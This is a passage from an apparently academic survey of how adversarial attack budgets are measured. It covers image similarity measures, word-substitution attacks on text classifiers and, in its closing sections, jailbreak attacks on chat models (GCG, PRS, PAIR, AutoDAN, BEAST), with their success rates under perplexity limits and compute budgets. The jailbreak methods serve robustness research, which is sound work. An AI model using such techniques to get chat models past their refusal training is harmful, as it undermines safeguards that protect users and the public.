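| PPGD | 0.5 | 7%, 9%, 25% | 68.6% |
| LPA | 0.5 | 14%, 27%, 45% | 98.4% |

People also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the smallest figures are close to this error rate. At the medium budget, PPGD was slightly harder to notice than the L2 attack and succeeded more often. LPA was easier to notice but almost always succeeded.

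For each attack and budget, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average distance with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 for LPIPS and 0.88 for L2. This is modest evidence for LPIPS, because seven attacks at three budgets give only 21 points, and AlexNet was the best of several networks tried on the same data. (They describe about 1,000 judgments for each point but give a total of 14,000, where 21 points would need 21,000.)

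The two LPIPS attacks also show that perturbations with the same budget can differ in visibility. At a budget of 0.5, people noticed LPA's perturbations three times as often as PPGD's. PPGD may use less of its budget, which would explain part of the difference.

### Training against an LPIPS budget

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on images from a faster version of LPA. Laidlaw and colleagues hoped that a broad budget would protect against kinds of attack not used in training. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks. Union accuracy counts only images that the classifier labels correctly under all four attacks.

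| Training | Unmodified images | L∞, 8/255 | Union of four attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| The worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, measured by the classifier itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, measured by AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

PAT reached the highest union accuracy without training on any of the four attacks, and took about a quarter as long as training on all of them. Its L∞ accuracy was about 20 points lower than that of L∞ training. On ImageNet-100, where the union also included the JPEG attack, PAT's union accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training.

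The CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on the size of the training perturbations. To save time, the fast version of LPA skips the final step that brings a perturbation back within the budget, so some training images exceed it. When Laidlaw and colleagues restored that step, the union accuracy of the self-measured version fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Training without the step at a budget of 0.4 gave a similar 4.9%, which supports their explanation that skipping it works like a larger budget. Reducing the AlexNet budget from 1 to 0.7 also lowered union accuracy, from 27.8% to 16.7%.

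The LPIPS budget seems to spread protection across different kinds of change, and larger perturbations don't fully explain this. Doubling the budget in StAdv training raised accuracy against StAdv from 53.9% to 76.1%, but union accuracy reached only 0.2%.

### Fooling the measuring network

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can look for images on which the distance is wrong. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) presents pairs of images that look different but have a small LPIPS distance, and pairs that look alike but have a large one.

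In one experiment they looked for visibly different images at a small LPIPS distance. They added slight noise to a photograph and used the LPIPS distance between the two versions as the budget. An optimiser then altered the photograph to bring it as close as possible to an unrelated one without exceeding that budget. Over 30 photographs, the altered images were about 16 times as far from the originals in L2 as the noisy copies were, and some looked completely different from the originals.

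In the other experiment, Kettunen and colleagues searched for nearly identical images at a large LPIPS distance by maximising LPIPS while limiting the L2 change. With features from VGG, another image classifier, the LPIPS distance between the original and the changed copy averaged 3.1 times the distance between two different photographs in the dataset.

Both failures are possible because LPIPS is far more sensitive to changes in some directions around an image than in others. Kettunen and colleagues estimated that a tiny perturbation in the most sensitive direction changes LPIPS roughly a hundred million times as much as an equally large one in the least sensitive direction. PPGD's step is designed to find the insensitive directions.

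*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) tested how often small changes to an image reverse a measure's judgment of which of two copies is closer to the original. It used 12,227 test examples from Zhang and colleagues on which all five human judges had agreed. Each attack altered the copy that the measure had placed closer. The PGD attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.015 on a 0–1 scale, just under 4/255, and a second attack changed a single pixel. The reversal rates below count only examples on which the measure agreed with the judges before the attack. DISTS is another measure based on network features, designed to compare structure and texture.

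| Measure | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matches human judgments more often than L2 does, but it is much easier to manipulate. A perturbation can't raise the L2 distance by more than its own L2 size, so it can only reverse L2 comparisons that were already fairly close. LPIPS has no comparably small limit. DISTS also matches human judgments often, and PGD reversed few of its comparisons, which suggests a measure can fit human judgment without being quite so fragile. However, the one-pixel attack still reversed two thirds of DISTS's comparisons.

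LPIPS can therefore fail as a budget in both of the ways that Sharif and colleagues described for pixel norms. Images that look similar can be far apart in LPIPS (a failure of necessity), and images that are close in LPIPS can look different (a failure of sufficiency). Most later experiments, including Ghildyal and Liu's main ones, test necessity.

Laidlaw and colleagues' human study helps show whether a small LPIPS distance is enough to keep a change hard to notice, because PPGD and LPA could exploit directions to which LPIPS is insensitive. At a budget of 0.5, people noticed only 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. The budget therefore worked reasonably well against attacks that only needed to fool a classifier. Kettunen and colleagues' attack was a harder test because it tried to make the picture look different.

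### Sturdier versions of LPIPS

Kettunen and colleagues' remedy, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over many random versions of the two images. It shifts, flips, shrinks and darkens both images in the same way and shuffles their colour channels. It also uses more of the network's layers and randomly switches off a few features. In the first experiment, this reduced the L2 distance from 16 times that of the noisy copy to 3 times. In the second, it reduced the LPIPS distance from 3.1 times the average between different photographs to 0.63 times. Agreement with people stayed about the same, at 69.2%.

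Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations for a precise distance, which would take a lot of computation in an attack that measures distance at every step. E-LPIPS also remains vulnerable to attacks made for ordinary LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu used StAdv to make 2,726 examples that reversed the choices of LPIPS with AlexNet, then tested the same examples on other measures. The examples reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct choices, compared with 6% for LPIPS with VGG. Adding 20 steps of PGD raised these rates to 33% for E-LPIPS and 43% for LPIPS with VGG.

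Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, used adversarial training instead. They refitted the weights w on Zhang and colleagues' data while an attack changed one of the two distorted copies. Averaged over the six groups of test images, the scores were:

| | No attack | L∞ attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 59.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 69.2% | 62.4% |

The gain under attack is only 2.5 points, and the attack was probably weak. Ghildyal and Liu reversed 78% of the correct choices made by LPIPS with AlexNet, using perturbations under 4/255. An attack that strong should push the score well below the chance level of 50%, but both scores here stayed near 60%.

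Ghazanfari and colleagues also maximised LPIPS directly, with an L∞ limit of 0.05. Nearly every ImageNet-100 image ended up at an LPIPS distance above 0.5, while R-LPIPS distances stayed far below 0.5. They treat 0.5 as the point at which people can see a change, citing Laidlaw and colleagues. But Laidlaw and colleagues' formula omits the square and the fitted weights, and most of their participants missed the changes at a budget of 0.5.

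A smaller R-LPIPS value doesn't by itself show that R-LPIPS is more robust than LPIPS, because halving every weight in a measure divides all its distances by four without changing which of two images is closer. The two measures would need a common scale. Kettunen and colleagues, for example, used the average distance between unrelated photographs.

The same problem affects a test of Laidlaw and colleagues' defended models. When LPA was bounded by R-LPIPS at 0.5 instead of by LPIPS, the accuracy of the AlexNet version of PAT on CIFAR-10 fell from 9.8% to 0.2%. With PPGD, it fell from 26.6% to 4.3%. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that their attacks are stronger. But if R-LPIPS gives smaller numbers for the same change, the new attacks had a larger budget. Ghazanfari and colleagues show example images in which they consider the changes invisible, but report no human test.

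LPA may also overstate robustness because it searches poorly. Rony and colleagues combined it with a search over ε to find the smallest successful LPIPS perturbation. On CIFAR-10, its typical median distance was 0.054. ALMA reached 0.006 with a similar number of queries, and an attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner reached 0.005 with about six times as many. LPA was designed for a fixed budget, which may account for some of the difference, but its distance was still about nine times ALMA's.

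### Structural similarity, colour difference and Wasserstein distance

Three older measures do not need a classifier's features, but each has weaknesses. SSIM, one of the three, averages its comparisons over the image, so a large change in a small area may hardly affect the score. Attacks can follow its gradient, but papers may use different versions of it. The German organisation appliedAI describes one version that combines information across the whole image and another that works in patches. Zhang and colleagues say that SSIM was not designed for shifts and other geometric changes.

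CIEDE2000 is a formula for how different two colours look. Differences below 1 are generally invisible, and those from 2 to 10 are visible at a glance. The formula compares pixels one at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the changes form a smooth tint or a speckled pattern. Attacks can minimise it with a penalty, as ALMA does. Published test values make the code easy to check. Using them, Rony and colleagues found that PerC-AL, an earlier attack based on CIEDE2000, computed both the distance and its gradient wrongly. On CIFAR-10, PerC-AL's median distance was 2.72, against 0.78 for ALMA with the same number of steps. These figures add up differences over a whole image, so the visibility thresholds for single colours don't apply to them.

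Wasserstein distance treats brightness as material and measures the work needed to move it around to turn one image into the other. The distance stays small when an image shifts slightly. In the earlier example of a white square on black, moving the square by one pixel gives an L2 distance of 9.8 but a Wasserstein distance of only one pixel per unit of brightness. If both images are first scaled to the same total brightness, uniform dimming doesn't change the distance. Attacks need a special iterative projection to stay within a Wasserstein budget.

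| Measure | What it can miss | How an attack can optimise it | Conditions for comparing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | changes that barely affect the network's features | penalty or approximate projection | same network, layers, weights and formula |
| SSIM | large changes in a small area | gradient | same version and settings |
| CIEDE2000 | the pattern that changed pixels form | penalty | correct code and the same way of adding up pixels |
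| Wasserstein | uniform dimming, if brightness is rescaled | special projection | same cost of movement and brightness scaling |

A distance in one of these measures can't be converted into a distance in another. Bezirganyan (2023), in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, tested whether LPIPS could serve as a common scale for Lp and Wasserstein attacks and concluded that it could not, because adversarial examples can fool the similarity measure as well.

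### Newer measures in 2025 and 2026

Several newer measures match human judgments more closely than LPIPS or are more robust to attack. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes DreamSim, a combination of three fine-tuned networks, as the best match to human preferences on NIGHTS, a dataset of image comparisons. However, DreamSim is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The paper builds its own measures from versions of CLIP (a model that matches images with text) trained to resist attacks, and reports that they are the most robust so far.

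LipSim trains a network to imitate DreamSim, but builds it to guarantee that its output never changes by more than its input. A small pixel perturbation therefore can't produce a large LipSim distance. But a visibly different image could still have nearly the same features, and an attack with a LipSim budget could exploit that.

None of these measures has become the standard budget for attacks. RobustBench and the 2026 rankings by Scionis and colleagues still use Lp norms. Papers still use LPIPS to measure similarity, including *GreedyPixel* (2025), which introduces an attack that changes individual pixels. The LPIPS formula in *GreedyPixel* gives each layer a single weight, whereas Zhang and colleagues give each feature its own, so two papers that report LPIPS may be using different formulas.

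## Text attacks and the similarity threshold

Pixel norms have no direct counterpart in text. A pixel value can change by 1/255 without anyone noticing, but even the smallest change to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a character that a reader can see. One changed word, or even one letter, can also reverse the meaning. Researchers who attack text classifiers mostly use four substitutes for a norm:

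- The number of words changed, often as a share of the text's length.
- Edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other.
- Sentence-embedding similarity. A neural network called a sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and 1 means that they point in the same direction.
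- Perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds the text. It is the geometric mean of 1/p over the words, where p is the probability the model gives each word. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 give a perplexity of 100.

Suppose the original sentence is "The meal was not cheap".

| Changed version | Words changed | Edit distance | Perplexity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
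| The meal was now cheap | 1 | 1 | ordinary | reversed |
| The meal was not chaep | 1 | 2 | high | kept |
| The meal was rather expensive | 2 | 13 | ordinary | kept |

Only the version with the smallest edit distance reverses the meaning. It would pass a perplexity limit, but the harmless misspelling might not.

Sentence encoders often fail to detect reversed meanings, though they should be better at it. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, replaced up to ten words in news articles and measured the similarity to the original. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left it above roughly 0.80, and attacks typically use a threshold of 0.85 or lower.

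A similarity threshold is a norm budget on embeddings. If two embeddings u and v have length 1, then ‖u − v‖₂² = 2 − 2·(their cosine similarity), so a minimum similarity of 0.98 allows an L2 distance of up to 0.2. As with LPIPS, the quality of the budget is limited by the network that produces the features.

### Human ratings of two word-swapping attacks

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes. TextFooler ranks words by importance to the prediction and replaces them one at a time. GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of changed texts and combines the most promising ones. Both find replacements using word embeddings that place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.

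The attacks targeted classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. For each attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues had ten people rate each of 100 successful examples on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

In one of TextFooler's successful attacks, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, and negative is arguably correct for the new text.

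The wording of the question affects people's answers. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In a separate test on single sentences from film reviews, people told TextFooler's sentences from unaltered ones 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

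### Success rates under stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints. They asked people whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to raise the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9. They also generated examples at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where people agreed on average that the meaning was the same. Finally, they rejected any change that introduced an error LanguageTool could detect.

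The next table shows the effect on BERT, a widely used language model, trained for each task. IMDB and Yelp contain whole reviews, and MR contains single sentences from film reviews. In SNLI and MNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another. The success rates count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Success before | Success after |
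|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The search method and the models stayed the same, so the drop of 71 to 88 points in success rate comes from the tighter constraints. Most of the original successes depended on loose constraints.

Loose constraints had also distorted the comparison between the two attacks. TextFooler's original paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, which could suggest a better search. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on MR under the same constraints:

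| Search method | Original TextFooler constraints | Stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.1%, 77 queries | 10.6%, 27 queries |
| GeneticAttack | 95.0%, 3,226 queries | 12.0%, 4,432 queries |

The paper doesn't explain why TextFooler's first figure is 91.1% here and 86.6% in the other table. GeneticAttack's search does slightly better under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from accepting worse substitutions. But GeneticAttack needs about 40 times as many queries under the original constraints and 160 times as many under the stricter ones. Unlike AttackBench, this comparison didn't set a common query limit, so it doesn't show which search would do better with the same number of queries.

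The word threshold reduced the attack's success rate the most. Removing it raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. On IMDB, the attack without a word threshold succeeded 87.1% of the time, slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied. IMDB reviews are long, so changing a few words probably barely moves the embedding, which would make the same sentence threshold a looser limit on long texts than on short ones.

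### Changes that pass the threshold but alter the meaning

Chiang and Lee found that word embeddings separate synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but place different forms of the same word, such as "recommend" and "recommends", even closer together than synonyms. Raising the similarity threshold therefore favours changes of word form, which are usually ungrammatical.

LanguageTool misses many of these errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, it found an average of only 0.97 errors. Morris and colleagues relied on LanguageTool when they reported that their stricter attack introduced no grammatical errors, so it may have missed some. Their success rates are also weak evidence about attacks that rephrase whole sentences, which can preserve the meaning while changing most of the words.

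Language models now make such rewriting easy. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite false claims to fool a fact-checking classifier. One claim dated a 2007 film to 2010. A rewrite that changes the year to 2007 may change the classifier's verdict, but only by correcting the claim. *AtomEval* therefore counts an attack as successful only if the original false claim can still be recovered from the rewrite. Its automatic test for this agreed with human labels on 87.5% of 400 examples.

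This stricter definition can reverse a ranking. The next table covers one rewriting style, making claims more complex, against a BERT-based classifier.

| Rewriting model | Classifier fooled | Classifier fooled and claim preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 51.7% |

In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B's success rate fell from 78.4% to 0.3%. In that test the model was instructed to remove or weaken factual details, so most of its rewrites were bound to change the claim. The usual filters would have missed much of the problem, since a minimum sentence similarity of 0.65 still left a success rate of 32.0%, and a perplexity limit of 100 left 48.0%.

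Human judges can also rate an attack much lower than automatic scores do. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well in automatic scoring, but human judges found that only 7% of its examples kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all the judged examples targeted an adversarially trained model, so the attack may have had to make larger changes than usual.

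Many papers still rely on automatic measures. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla, uses a similarity threshold and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked it against human judgments. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) reports sentence-encoder similarity, the share of tokens changed and the number of queries. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.)

### Using gradients to choose words

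An image attack can take a small step along the gradient, but a text attack can't move a word one hundredth of the way towards another word. The gradient is still useful because the model represents every token as an embedding, and the loss has a slope with respect to each number in it. If g is that gradient at one position, replacing the token's embedding e with another embedding e′ changes the loss by approximately

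g · (e′ − e).

This is the same linear approximation as in the fast gradient sign method. One backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position. But the distance between two tokens can be large, so the estimate is often poor. So the attack uses it only to make a shortlist, computes the true loss for some of the candidates with forward passes, and keeps the best one.

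Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known attack of this kind on language models, tests 128 candidates at each step in one common setting, so each step takes well over a hundred queries, compared with two for PGD. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) avoids the backward pass by predicting the gradient, but still uses the true loss to choose among the candidates.

### One perplexity limit for every attack

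A jailbreak is an attack that gets a chat model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker can usually write anything, so there may be no original text that the input has to resemble. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox, gives this as a reason that distance limits are of little use for comparing jailbreaks.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose requiring the input to resemble ordinary text instead. They measure this with a bigram model, which estimates the probability of each token from the one before it:

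P(b after a) = (times b follows a) / (times a occurs).

The counts come from a collection of about a trillion tokens. The model adds one to the count of every pair so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of the seven values of 1/P. Every window in an input must have a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets.

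A text's perplexity is the same for every chat model under attack if it is computed from a table of counts. Using the perplexity each chat model assigns would give every target a different limit. Researchers can also look up in the table which pairs of tokens made a text improbable.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests. They used another language model to judge whether each attack succeeded. The table gives the average success rates. "Adapted" means they modified the attack to search only among texts within the limit, much as PGD projects an image back into its budget.

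| Attack | Method | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | random changes of tokens, with a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | changes of tokens shortlisted by gradient | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | genetic algorithm that produces fluent text | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | rewriting by another language model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | beam search for fluent text | 10% | 10% |

The original PRS and GCG produced very improbable text, so the limit reduced their success almost to zero. It had little effect on the other three attacks, so applying it to unmodified attacks would have ranked the two strongest last. Once all five were adapted to the limit, they ranked in their original order again.

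PRS performs best on all ten models. The adapted GCG ranks second on average, but on four of the models at least one of the three fluent attacks outperforms it.

The limit is also stricter in some languages than in others. It rejected 0.3% of the requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish. An attack in Finnish would therefore be much more constrained than one in English.

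### Counting operations instead of queries

Boreiko and colleagues also count the floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, that each attack uses. A forward pass through a language model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations for L tokens, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. A forward pass over 100 tokens in a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes about 1.4 trillion operations. A query takes more operations when the model is larger or the text is longer, and a query count doesn't reflect this difference.

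Counting operations showed that one defence made the attack slower but no less successful. On one model, PRS reached a 62% success rate under both the bigram limit and a limit based on the model's own perplexity, but it needed about 4.5 times as many operations under the second. If testers had allowed too few operations, they could have wrongly concluded that the second limit made the model more robust.

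Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plot success against cumulative operations for GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which puts each request into a randomly chosen template. These are their results for one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Attack | Success within ten steps | Trillions of operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 75% | 79.9 |
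| JailBroken | 67% | 40.9 |
| GCG | 52% | 521.2 |

PAIR has the highest success rate, but JailBroken reaches 50% with about half the computation. However, every attack stops after ten steps, so attacks that use less computation per step than GCG never use as many operations in total. The results don't show how well they would do with as many operations as GCG.

The results also depend on which operations are counted. Ehghaghi and colleagues include those of the model that judges each response, which has 8 billion parameters. On a target with only 0.5 billion parameters, JailBroken needed 8.2 trillion operations to reach 50%. By their formula, generating ten responses would take only about 3 trillion, so the judge must account for most of the total. They conclude that larger models offer little extra protection against JailBroken, because it needs only 2.8 times as many operations on the 7-billion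 version as on the 0.5-billion version. But the judge's operations don't increase with the target's size, so the number used to attack the target itself probably rises much more.

Other papers don't count work done before the attack. *RL-ATTACK*, for example, trains its attacker on offline models and counts only the later queries to the target. *AdversariaLLM* records queries, running time and operations separately, so researchers can compare attacks by whichever measure matters to them.

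Even with equal computation, an attack's success rate depends on how it divides it between improving the input and sampling answers. Chat models can give different answers to the same input, but most attacks use nearly all their computation to improve the input and then test a single answer. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) used some of the computation to sample more answers instead, and counted an attack as successful if any answer was harmful. This raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at the same number of operations.

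Part of such a gain comes from a different definition of success, which requires only one harmful answer among several draws. If an input produces a harmful answer 2% of the time, at least one of 50 draws is harmful 64% of the time. Drawing more answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. The judge in Boreiko and colleagues' main experiments wrongly flagged 4% of the answers that people considered unsuccessful. If such errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 87% of the time. Beyer and colleagues used a different judge, designed to make few such errors.
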